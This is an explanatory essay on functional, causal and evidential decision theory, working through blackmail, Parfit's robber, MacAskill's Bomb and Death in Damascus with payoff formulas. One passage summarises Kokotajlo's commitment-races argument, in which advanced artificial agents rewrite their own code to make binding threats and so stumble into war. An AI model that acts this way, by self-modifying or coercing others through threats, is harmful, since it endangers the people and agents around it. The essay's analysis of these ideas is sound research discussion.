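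A reader named James, commenting on Schwarz's post in 2022, correctly replied that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough for the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. But Schwarz answered that his objection only needs one possible case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough. Suppose the blackmailer threatens one refuser in ten million. Refusing then costs ten cents on average, so FDT recommends that a refuser who is threatened accept ruin rather than pay $1. James's point narrows the range of cases it applies to, but doesn't answer the objection.

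Yudkowsky and Soares accept verdicts of this kind and hold that an agent should choose the act with the best hypothetical result, even if she does badly in her actual situation. Ten million payers would lose $10 million in total, while ten million refusers would lose $1 million, all of it borne by one person. As in the case of the driver, both sides can agree about which policy was best beforehand, but they disagree about whether that gives the victim a reason to accept ruin now.

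Another reader of Schwarz's post quotes a different defence of FDT, which holds that a victim who refuses is very likely a hypothetical version of herself, and that her refusal keeps the real person from receiving the threat. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. FDT doesn't need this defence. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the hypothetical situations an agent imagines only as tools for comparing acts, so she can be certain that she is real and has received the demand, and still refuse.

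Schwarz also objects, more technically, that FDT can't be an answer to the ordinary question of what would happen if the victim refused. In the example with a 0.09% error rate, 99.91% of the probability that makes refusing look good belongs to situations in which she receives no demand and so refuses nothing. Yet it is trivially true that if she were to refuse, she would refuse. Schwarz recommends restating the theory so that she compares suppositions about what FDT recommends, without any claim about what would happen if she performed the act. This change wouldn't affect the arithmetic, but it would remove one attractive argument for FDT, that it gives a better answer than CDT to the question "What would happen if I did this?"

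Changing the size of the demand shows that intuitions don't all favour CDT. James contrasts paying $1 to avoid a loss of $100,000, which seems sensible, with paying $99,000 to avoid the same loss, which he thinks is probably a mistake. Under CDT, the victim pays in both cases. Under FDT, if the blackmailer threatens all payers and 1% of refusers, she pays the $1 but refuses to pay the $99,000. Someone who shares both intuitions may therefore prefer FDT's verdicts here. But the second intuition could come from anger at the blackmailer, just as gratitude may affect people's judgments about the driver. A victim who would rather be ruined than submit has different utilities, and may refuse under CDT too.

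### Whether the threatener would carry it out

Without the program, the blackmailer would have to decide whether to publish after his victim refused, when publishing would cost him $1,000,000 and gain him nothing. If he follows CDT and cares only about these amounts, he won't publish. A victim who knows this can ignore him under all three theories. The blackmailer doesn't face this choice in one of Schwarz's own blackmail stories, because the victim refuses by exposing him, which also makes the indiscretion public.

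Real threats often fall between an empty bluff and an unstoppable program. Let k be the probability that the threatener harms someone who refuses, and h the probability that he harms someone who pays. Under CDT and EDT, a victim who has received the threat expects to lose c + hL by paying and kL by refusing. She pays if k − h is greater than c/L. Under FDT, the chance of receiving the threat also matters, and refusing is the better policy when

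b/a < (c + hL)/(kL)

If h is 0 and k is 1, this is the earlier rule. If the blackmailer carries out only one threat in ten, the limit on b/a rises from 0.1% to 1%.

The blackmailer gains $1,000 from a victim who pays and loses $1,000,000 if the program runs its course, so he should start it only if he is more than 99.9% confident that she will pay. If half his possible victims are payers and half are refusers, threats are profitable on average when 1,000 × a is greater than 1,000,000 × b, where a is the chance that he threatens a payer and b is the chance that he threatens a refuser. Because he and his victim would suffer equal damage, this is exactly the condition under which refusing is her better policy. FDT therefore recommends refusing a blackmailer who is accurate enough to profit from an even mixture. A blackmailer who is right 99% of the time makes money only if more than about 91%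 of his possible victims are payers.

FDT can also help the person making the threat. Suppose the blackmailer has no program, but his victims can predict whether he will publish. Nearly all of them would pay if his decision function returned "publish", and they would refuse if it returned "back down". As long as more than 99.9% of victims would pay someone who publishes, under FDT he should publish when one of them refuses, even though publishing can then only hurt him. This resembles FDT's argument for paying the driver, since in both cases the agent accepts a loss because he benefits from others predicting that he will.

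Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) discusses a moral version of this problem. A government might be able to prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliation would kill many innocent people and do no good once the attack had happened. Kavka argued that it could be right to form the intention to do something that it would be wrong to do. But a rational and good person can't simply decide to have such an intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. The man in Parfit's desert has the same difficulty with his promise. Kavka thought it might even be right for someone who needs to make the threat believable to corrupt her own character.

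Parfit tells a story, which he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery" after the economist Thomas Schelling, about a victim who changes himself to escape a threat. A man breaks into Parfit's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. If Parfit gives him the gold, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, since they could describe his car to the police. If Parfit refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. So Parfit drinks a drug that makes him briefly and visibly irrational. He begs the robber to go on hurting him and to kill the children he loves. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, and the robber has less reason to fear him as a witness, so the robber's best option is to flee.

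In the formula, h is so high that paying offers little protection, and k is also high. Drinking the drug reduces the danger because the robber sees its effect and can still change his plans. CDT therefore recommends drinking it. So do EDT and FDT, because the robber has already chosen his victim and would not otherwise realise that threats were useless. In mechanical blackmail, the drug would be worthless once the program was running, but it could save the victim $1,000 if she took it earlier, in front of a blackmailer who was still deciding whether to start the program.

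Parfit thinks it is rational to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is still irrational. He draws the same distinction between having a useful disposition and acting rationally when he discusses the promise in the desert. A defender of FDT can accept his advice about the robber but reject this distinction in mechanical blackmail. If the blackmailer can already tell that she would refuse, refusing is the rational act according to FDT, and she needs no drug to make her do it.

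### Threateners who ignore predictions

If the victim follows FDT, a blackmailer can make her pay by increasing b. The simplest way is to commit to threatening people whatever he predicts they will do. If she knows about this commitment and takes it as given, a equals b, and FDT recommends paying him just as it recommends paying the robber on the path.

Ignoring predictions is also dangerous for the blackmailer. With perfect predictions and threats that he always carries out, the two of them gain or lose these amounts, with his result first:

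| Blackmailer's policy | Victim pays | Victim refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten only predicted payers | +1,000, −1,000 | 0, 0 |
| Threaten regardless | +1,000, −1,000 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |

If the target's policy is fixed, the threatener never does better by ignoring his predictions of whether she will pay. Ignoring them benefits him only if it gets her to pay when she would otherwise have refused. Similarly, a policy of refusal benefits her only if it gets him to leave refusers alone, so each wants the other to adapt.

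In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this can go wrong for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether someone's bad behaviour created their present options. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect to get away with it and give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. His model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels without seeing the other do it, they crash.

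An agent acts first in this sense if the other agent learns of her commitment while still free to respond to it, even if she makes that commitment later. If a blackmailer can predict that his victim will commit next week to refusing, he may have to adapt today. This also gives each side a reason to commit before it has thought carefully, since an agent who spends longer learning about the other may discover a commitment and give in to it.

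In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced artificial agents each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas from bargaining theory to decide what counts as a fair division. When they meet many years later, a demand that seems reasonable to one looks like bullying to the other. Neither can back down, so the commitments they made to prevent threats lead to war.

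It is unclear what FDT recommends to the victim in such a race. One might reply that the blackmailer's commitment can itself depend on a prediction. Suppose he chose to ignore further predictions because he expected her to pay people who do so. If her decision function refused even them, he would have had no reason to commit, so FDT recommends refusing. If he would have threatened her whatever he expected, FDT recommends paying. FDT may therefore recommend different responses to two blackmailers who send the same demand.

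She may not know which kind she is facing. Let t be the probability that a fanatic threatens her, which is the same whatever her policy, and let m be the probability that a calculating blackmailer threatens her if she is a payer. He never threatens a refuser. If we ignore the small chance that both threaten her, a is t + m and b is t. When c/L is 0.001, refusing is better only if m is more than 999 times t. A few fanatics can therefore make paying the better policy, which gives calculating blackmailers a reason to pose as fanatics.

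When both agents predict each other, someone applying FDT must also decide whose policy responds to whose. The answer is simple in Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem because the blackmailer has made himself the one who responds. Yudkowsky and Soares note that comparing whole policies instead of single acts can matter when several agents are involved, but they leave those cases aside. Comparing policies doesn't settle who responds to whom, since the blackmailer can also have a policy for responding to the victim's policy.

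It is hard to tell how serious the problem is. Kokotajlo calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and supports them with informal arguments and examples, though he later added that they had stood up well. To the objection that costly threats are rare among people today, he replies that artificial agents could bind themselves more firmly by changing their own code, and that some of them might have less to fear from retaliation. He also recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to make any threat credible.

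The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued at first that an artificial superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. A threat it doesn't know about can't influence it. But two agents who both avoid looking could still make incompatible commitments, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposal might keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster. For example, if two agents have to divide $100 and have committed to demanding $55 and $50, the proposal would aim to keep their dispute over $5 from costing them the whole $100.

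## Paying to avoid a visible bomb

A victim who would refuse to pay a very accurate blackmailer comes to harm only if the blackmailer misjudges her. The philosopher William MacAskill used this kind of mistake in *Bomb*, a case from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

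A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box the agent would choose. She put a bomb in Left if the simulated agent took Right, and otherwise put nothing there. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the only person left in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet anyone again or face another choice that someone has predicted.

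Because the universe is otherwise empty, taking Left can't earn her a reputation or deter anyone. Under CDT she treats the bomb as fixed and pays $100 to stay alive. She also pays under EDT, because she has already updated on the bomb. MacAskill argues that under FDT she takes Left and burns, because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, the box would be empty, and she could take it for free. He finds this less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, agrees and describes the verdict as setting oneself on fire for no benefit.

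If Left were closed, EDT would join FDT in recommending it, because taking Left would be excellent evidence that the box was empty. CDT's advice would depend on what the agent expected to do. If she were sure that she would take Left, she would expect it to be empty and could take it safely, but if she were sure that she would take Right, she would expect a bomb in Left and pay to avoid it.

### What each choice costs on average

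Assume for now that the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left, so that the predictor forecast what the agent would do in exactly her present situation. Let e be the error rate and L the value of her life in dollars. If her policy is to take Left even when it holds a bomb, she meets a bomb only when the predictor errs, so she loses eL on average. If her policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb, she meets one with probability 1 − e and loses 100(1 − e) on average. Left is the better policy when

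eL < 100(1 − e)

which is the same as L < 100(1 − e)/e.

| Error rate | Left is the better policy if her life is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about 10²⁶ dollars |
| 1 in a million | about $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $999,900 |
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 |

In MacAskill's case, FDT recommends Right only to someone who values her life above about a trillion times the world's annual output. Someone who values her life at ten million dollars loses 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average by taking Left and almost $100 by taking Right. But at an error rate of 1%, FDT recommends Right to anyone who values her life above $9,900.

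The same inequality gives the condition for refusing a blackmailer who demands $100 and is equally likely to misjudge payers and refusers. FDT also recommends Right to an agent who puts survival before any amount of money, because a policy of taking Left would very occasionally kill her and a policy of taking Right never would. MacAskill's objection therefore concerns someone who would accept a tiny risk of death to save $100. Most people would, since they accept a far greater risk when they drive across town for a bargain.

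FDT's verdict also depends on how firmly she trusts the description of the case. Suppose Left contains a bomb with probability z whatever her policy is, perhaps because the story about the predictor is false. Taking Left then costs about zL on average, while taking Right on seeing a bomb still costs about $100. If her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, FDT recommends Right once z exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Hardly anyone could trust such a strange story that firmly, even before seeing the bomb. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) thinks an agent with even slight doubts about the set-up should nearly always take Right. Real people in a room with a bomb can therefore follow FDT and pay. MacAskill's objection still stands because a thought experiment can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts.

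One reader of MacAskill's essay suspects that the fire distorts people's judgement. He writes that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although FDT has nothing to do with that choice. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, taking Left then costs $10 on average and taking Right costs $99. An agent who follows FDT and sees the fine in Left will still accept it rather than pay $100. That seems odd too, so horror at burning can't be the only reason people object. But it is easier to imagine accepting an occasional $1,000 fine to save $89 on average.

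### What the simulated agent sees

Wei Dai, who proposed a relative of FDT called updateless decision theory (UDT), pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's essay that the case leaves out an important fact, namely whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left or an empty box.

The real agent may find Left empty or find a bomb there, so she has four possible policies. The table gives the average loss from each, calculated before she looks:

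| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | eL | eL |
| Left if it is empty, Right if there is a bomb | 100(1 − e) | 100e |
| Always take Right | 100 | 100 |
| Right if Left is empty, Left if there is a bomb | 100(1 − e) + eL | (1 − e)L + 100e |

If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the choice is between the policies in the top two rows, and the earlier calculation applies. With an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, always taking Left is best for any ordinary value of L.

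If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The simulated agent then takes Left, so, barring an error, the predictor leaves Left empty for the real agent too. Being willing to pay on seeing a bomb doesn't make a bomb more likely, because the predictor never examined how the agent would respond to one. This policy costs 10⁻²² dollars on average. An FDT agent who sees a bomb can conclude that the predictor has erred and pay the $100, as CDT and EDT agents would.

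MacAskill's explanation of FDT's verdict fits only the version in which the simulated agent sees a bomb, because in that version her response to a bomb determines the prediction. He probably had that version in mind, but the note makes it hard to be sure. If the simulated agent reads everything the real agent reads, the predictor must have written the note before running the simulation, so the note couldn't report the result.

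*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) calls the original problem confusing and underspecified, and offers a more precise version named *Bomb\**. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, by a method the post doesn't specify, and leaves no note. If the agent takes Right, a glitter bomb goes off and she has to spend hours cleaning her living room. FDT recommends Left if the cleaning is bad enough to outweigh a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning.

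A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* considers a version that instead keeps the note and has the predictor forecast the agent's actual choice. As with Newcomb's open boxes, an agent could resolve to do the opposite of what she reads, and a predictor who almost never errs could then hardly ever leave her an accurate note. If notes are that rare, nearly all predictions concern people who receive none. The best policy is then to take Left without a note and Right after a credible note about a bomb, so FDT again recommends paying.

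An agent who doesn't know what the simulated agent saw can combine the two columns of the table using s, the probability that the simulated agent saw a bomb. With MacAskill's error rate, always taking Left is better than paying whenever a bomb is visible if L is below roughly s × 10²⁶ dollars. Even if s is one in a million, the limit is 10²⁰ dollars. Doubt about what the simulated agent saw therefore makes little practical difference, while similar doubt about the predictor's accuracy can easily change the verdict.

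### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill bases his objection on a general principle as well as on the shocking example. Under this principle, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent who knows for certain which state of the world she is in, and what each act would bring her, should choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need to calculate expected utility, because she has no probabilities to weigh. In Bomb, the agent knows that Left will kill her and Right will cost her $100, so taking Left violates the principle.

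MacAskill argues that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle would apply to near-certainty even if nobody should be completely certain of a fact such as whether a bomb is real. The expected costs support his point about near-certainty. If she judges after looking that the bomb is real with probability q, Left has an expected cost of qL and Right costs $100. With L at $1,000,000, Right is better as long as q is above 0.01%.

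Several readers of his essay noticed that Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying the driver in Parfit's desert. Under the principle, an agent should also take both transparent boxes and pay a blackmailer whose program is already running. Anyone who thinks even a perfectly selfish traveller should pay the driver must therefore reject the principle or find a reason to exempt that case. Defenders of CDT and EDT can accept the principle without exceptions.

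Both CDT and EDT satisfy the principle in these cases, so another reader's complaint that it only judges FDT by CDT's standards isn't quite right. But the principle does assume that an agent should weigh her acts by what she knows after looking, which FDT's defenders deny. So it gives an undecided person a reason to reject FDT only if the principle seems more obvious to her than the case for paying the driver.

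### The gambler's regret

Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who bets at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then says the bet looks foolish now that she knows the result. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, he replies that the bet was still a good one, and that taking Left is good in the same way. If 10²⁴ agents follow this policy, about one of them burns and the others save nearly 10²⁶ dollars between them.

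The comparison leaves out an important difference, since Demski's gambler has already lost her money and has nothing left to decide, while the agent in Bomb can still save herself for $100. A defender of CDT can agree that the gambler bet wisely and still think she should leave without paying if nobody can make her pay.

Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a bet that matches Bomb better. A good predictor offers to bet $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin, and neither can force the other to pay. If she wins, he pays only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing. If his predictions are perfect, an agent who would pay gains 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average, and one who would back out gains nothing. Once the agent has lost, she should keep her dollar according to Guaranteed Payoffs but hand it over according to FDT.

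Many people will agree with FDT about the coin, but, as with the driver, this may be because a promise is involved. An agent who accepts a bet has agreed to its terms, whereas the agent in Bomb has agreed to nothing. The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to supply the missing agreement by recommending one general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. An agent who has made this commitment takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, even though the act may be irrational by ordinary standards.

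This makes it easier to imagine why someone might take Left, and it requires no claim about changing the past. But it gives an agent who never made the commitment no reason to take Left, and FDT recommends Left to her as well. The post also leaves open whether a human being could keep such a commitment when facing a real bomb. If fear would make her take Right, an accurate predictor would foresee that and put the bomb in Left. Nearly everyone who sees the bomb will take Right. Even if half of all agents would take Left on seeing a bomb, they would make up only about one in a trillion trillion of the people who see one.

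Demski also demands that anyone who describes a decision problem have in mind a definite way that agents come to face it. One can then judge a policy by how well it does across everyone who goes through that process. He illustrates the disagreement with a game tree, a diagram of every choice and chance event in order. FDT selects the plan with the best average result over the whole tree, while CDT selects the best act from the point the agent has reached, however unlikely she was to reach it.

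MacAskill's case largely meets this demand, once he specifies what the simulated agent sees. An agent who takes Left can still face the bomb because the predictor sometimes errs. If it never erred, no such agent could face the bomb, and Demski's complaint would be stronger. His demand is still useful because different processes can put an agent in front of the same boxes. Suppose an experimenter secretly puts a bomb in Left for one agent in 1,000, regardless of the prediction. Taking Left then costs someone who values her life at $1,000,000 about $1,000 on average, so FDT recommends Right. Readers who imagine simply finding themselves beside a bomb may be imagining a case like this.

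However, meeting the demand doesn't show that the agent should follow the best plan for the whole tree. Whether the agent should do so is also the point of disagreement in the cases of the driver and the blackmailer.

Defenders of FDT also cannot always blame bad luck. In another case from Bentham's Bulldog, everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor simulates each person and wakes only those he expects to painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. He is right 99.9% of the time. Let W be the value of waking and g the harm of losing the leg, in the same units. People who would cut off the leg expect 0.999(W − g), and people who would not expect 0.001W. FDT therefore recommends cutting it off if g is less than about 99.9% of W.

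In this case a correct prediction leads to the injury, so the comparison with the gambler doesn't help. FDT's defender has to make the same kind of argument she makes about the driver, that people who would keep their legs hardly ever wake up. But the agent has already woken up, and she would be giving up a leg for a benefit she already has. Someone who would pay the driver $1,000 after the ride may reasonably wonder whether she still believes the argument when it requires her to lose a leg.

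### Whether she might be the simulation

According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, MacAskill is wrong to say that the agent takes Left knowing that she will burn. If the simulated agent sees everything the real one sees, the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking Left burns nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real Left box empty.

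The post gives a simpler example of the same uncertainty. A woman wakes in a white room after someone has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, a box in front of her contains $10,000, and if tails, a $100 fine. The room looks the same either way, so she can't tell how the coin landed. She should take the box, since it is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars on average. According to the post, it is a mistake to ask what she should do *if the coin landed tails*, because she has no way of knowing that it did. On this account, asking what the agent should do given that the bomb is real is the same mistake.

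Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the agents, simulated or real, who see a bomb. The simulated agent always sees one. If she would take Left, the real agent sees one only when the predictor errs, so she should be almost certain that she is the simulated agent. If she would take Right, the real agent nearly always sees a bomb too, so she should think she is about equally likely to be either agent.

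Whether this matters to her depends on what she cares about. In his comment on MacAskill's essay, Dai considers an agent who is selfish in what he calls an indexical way, meaning she cares only about whoever she herself turns out to be. She reasons that her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated, because the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, but that Left will kill her if she is real. She therefore takes Right, however unlikely she is to be real. Dai thinks people plausibly do have selfish values of this kind. UDT can't represent them, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". He sees this as a problem for UDT as advice to humans, but not for artificial agents, which people could build without such values.

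Someone replied to Dai that even a selfish agent would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but noted that the agent had made no such commitment and could now rationally take Right. So the possibility that she may be simulated gives her a reason to take Left only if she cares about the person outside the simulation.

Even caring about that person may not lead an agent who follows CDT to take Left. Suppose the agent values the real person's life and money as her own and sets L at $1,000,000. Let w be the probability that she herself is real. Taking Left costs wL on average. Taking Right costs $100 either way, because a simulated agent who takes Right causes the real one to pay. Left is better only if w is below 100/L, so she must be more than 99.99% sure that she is simulated. She can be that sure if she already expects to take Left. If she expects to take Right, w is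 about one half and Left would cost about $500,000 on average, so she takes Right.

A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) argues that CDT and FDT should agree whenever the agent can't rule out being simulated, since a simulated choice causes the prediction. This works for Newcomb's problem if the agent, simulated or not, cares about the real agent's money. An even chance of being simulated would then be more than enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing, which would be worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 more than two-boxing. In Bomb, however, CDT can recommend either box.

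Bentham's Bulldog had given two replies to the suggestion that the agent may be simulated. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent, being conscious, knows she isn't the simulation. Second, decision theory usually assumes self-interest, so if she were the simulated agent, she would not care what happened to the real one. The second reply is Dai's point, and it succeeds for an agent with purely selfish values.

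*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, written in answer to Bentham's Bulldog, sets a condition that conflicts with his first reply. It argues that one can compare decision theories sensibly only if agents know in advance what kinds of simulation they might be in. In the discussion below the post, the author adds that the simulated and real agents must have the same information, so that neither can tell which she is. If the real agent could tell from her consciousness that she was real and choose differently, the simulation would predict her choice poorly.

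But the predictor only needs the agent and the program to choose alike. An unconscious program could go through the same steps as the agent, including "I am conscious, so I am real", and reach the same choice. That step would be true of the agent and false of the program, but the prediction would still be accurate. Some people doubt that such a program is possible. One commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. If so, the stipulation that the program is unconscious fails, but the selfish agent still has her reason to take Right.

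Nate Soares would question whether she can be selfish in this way. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), he argues that if an agent's algorithm runs in many places, there is no further fact about which instance is really her. An agent who accepted this could not sensibly ask whether she was the real one while the instances were alike. But she could care more about an instance that would burn than about one that would only stop running.

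The dispute disappears if the predictor does not simulate the agent. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* imagines the predictor carefully analysing the agent's brain instead. If this analysis creates no second agent, the woman looking at the bomb can be sure that she is real. Her decision function and the prediction are as closely linked as before, so FDT still recommends Left, and she takes it knowing that it will kill her, as MacAskill objected.

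## Paying to escape a death that has been predicted

The agent in Bomb can be sure that paying $100 will save her life. In *Death in Damascus*, a case from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), paying to escape may take the agent to the place where she will die. A woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book gives a time and a place, and she dies if and only if she is there at that time. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death wrote the entry before they met and can't change it, but he is very good at predicting where people will be.

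Suppose her life is worth 1,000,000 to her, the journey costs 1,000, and Death is always right. If flight counts as a cost, the possible results are:

| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| She flees | 999,000 | −1,000 |

Under EDT, she is certain that Death is in Damascus given that she stays, and in Aleppo given that she flees. Staying is therefore worth 0 and fleeing −1,000, so she stays. FDT gives the same figures, because if her decision function returned "flee", Death would have written "Aleppo" in his book. Under both theories she dies in Damascus without paying the fare.

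This verdict also holds if Death sometimes errs, as long as he errs equally often in both cities. If his error rate is e, staying is worth e × 1,000,000 and fleeing is worth 1,000 less. But if he finds 99% of those who stay and only 98% of those who flee, staying is worth 10,000 and fleeing 19,000, so EDT and FDT recommend fleeing. They do so whenever the rate for those who stay exceeds the rate for those who flee by more than c/L, which here is a tenth of a percentage point.

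### Why CDT can't settle on a city

Let p be the probability that Death is waiting in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is worth (1 − p) × 1,000,000 and fleeing is worth p × 1,000,000 − 1,000. Once the agent settles on either option, she has a reason to switch to the other. If she is sure that she will stay, p is 1, so fleeing looks better by 999,000. If she is sure that she will flee, p is 0, so staying looks better by 1,001,000.

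Philosophers call an act *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent who supposes that she has decided on it. Under CDT, two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but choosing either city is not ratifiable here. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) reports that Gibbard and Harper thought this instability was the right result. It arises even if Death predicts only slightly better than chance, because staying is ratifiable only if Death is right no more than 50.05% of the time.

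Two later causal decision theorists, Frank Arntzenius in *No Regrets* (2008) and James Joyce in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), drew on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent treats her own leanings as evidence. Levinstein and Soares give the example of an agent who starts out 90% confident that she will stay. On the scale used here, staying is then worth 100,000 to her and fleeing 899,000. She expects herself to do what looks best, so she becomes more confident that she will flee. But this also makes her more confident that Death is in Aleppo, so she has to calculate again. If her confidence in staying falls to 70%, the figures become 300,000 and 699,000, and fleeing still looks better. If it falls to 40%, they become 600,000 and 399,000, and staying looks better.

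Deliberation ends when the two acts are worth the same:

(1 − p)L = pL − c

which gives p = 1/2 + c/(2L), or 0.5005. Since Death is always right, p is also her probability of staying, so she ends up giving 50.05% to staying and 49.95% to fleeing. Each act is then worth 499,500. Yudkowsky and Soares count staying as a gain of 1,000 instead of counting flight as a cost, so their figure is 500,500. A higher fare shifts the balance towards staying. At $500,000, for example, she would give staying 75%.

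This tells the agent what to believe about her choice, but causal decision theorists disagree about what she should then do. Arntzenius thinks CDT offers no further guidance. Joyce allows her to pick either city. Harper argued in 1986 that she should randomise between them with the probabilities she has reached. In an earlier version of their paper, Levinstein and Soares support randomising by arguing that someone who often faced such cases, and each time thought she was about 50% likely to stay but stayed 90% of the time, would have badly calibrated beliefs.

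If Death can also foresee how these agents resolve their indecision, they all die, and those who randomise in Harper's way pay the fare almost half the time. Levinstein and Soares find it odd that CDT permits an agent to pay for a journey she knows will end in her death. The cost so far is small, averaging about $500 per person, and paying doesn't reduce the agent's chance of survival, which was already zero.

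However, CDT can lead her to lose money in other ways. *Death in Damascus*, an article on LessWrong, adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. She must buy or decline it at the same moment as she picks a city. At the balance point, she thinks she would have about an even chance of surviving in either city, so the ticket seems worth about $5.50 and she buys it. Once she has chosen, she expects to die and will sell the ticket back for a cent. She knew all along that Death would find her, but under CDT she values the ticket by asking whether she *would* survive if she stayed or fled, with his location held fixed.

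### A coin that Death can't predict

In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), a merchant offers the agent a coin toss that will choose the city for her. Death can foresee whether she will accept, but not how the coin will land, because it is truly random. If she accepts, she has a 50% chance of living, but if she chooses a city herself, Death will be there.

Suppose the coin costs $1 and the fare to Aleppo is still $1,000. The toss is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499,499. Under EDT and FDT, staying is worth 0 and travelling to Aleppo is worth −1,000, so she buys the coin. She would buy it even if Death were right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time.

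Under CDT she compares the coin with the values that staying and fleeing have for a fixed p. Whatever p is, the average of those two values is

[(1 − p) × 1,000,000 + p × 1,000,000 − 1,000] / 2 = 499,500

The coin gives her each city with probability 0.5, so it is worth this average minus the $1 price. At least one of the cities is worth 499,500 or more, so the coin never ranks first. At the balance point, each city is worth $1 more than the coin. Ahmed proves the same result for a version in which travel is free, and concludes that CDT is false.

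Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin if they really met Death. The stakes are much higher than before. Of 1,000 agents who buy the coin, about 500 live, while all 1,000 who choose for themselves die. Their reading of CDT also seems fair here, because the calculation doesn't depend on how an agent arrives at p. Joyce returned to deliberation and stability in a 2018 chapter, but requiring an agent's beliefs to be stable can't by itself make her buy the coin, since the argument covers stable and unstable beliefs alike.

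### Replies on behalf of CDT

An agent who can randomise for free has no reason to pay for a coin. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, points out that the agent could flip her own penny or let her indecision randomise her choice. Harper had assumed that Death could foresee which probabilities she would use but not which city she would end up choosing. On that assumption, she has about an even chance of surviving without paying the merchant.

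Schwarz develops this reply in a blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*. An undecided agent must break the tie somehow, and Death may or may not be able to foresee how. Schwarz distinguishes four cases. With free travel, survival worth 1,000,000 and a $1 coin, the average results are:

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 500,000 | 499,999 |
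| The coin only | 500,000 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 499,999 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the top two rows because an agent who remains undecided is already unpredictable without paying for it. An agent following EDT either buys an unnecessary coin or goes to a city where Death is waiting. But CDT does far worse in the third row, which is the case Ahmed described, so its advantage in the top two rows doesn't answer that case.

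Schwarz also questions whether CDT recommends indecision in that row. If Death can foresee how an undecided agent will break the tie, the agent knows she will die, so being undecided is worth 0 to her. Staying, fleeing and tossing the coin all look better, so she can't remain undecided. She can't settle on the coin either. Once she is sure she will toss it, she no longer expects Death to know her destination, so going straight to Aleppo gives her the same chance of survival and saves $1. No act or state of indecision is stable, which Schwarz admits is "a little awkward".

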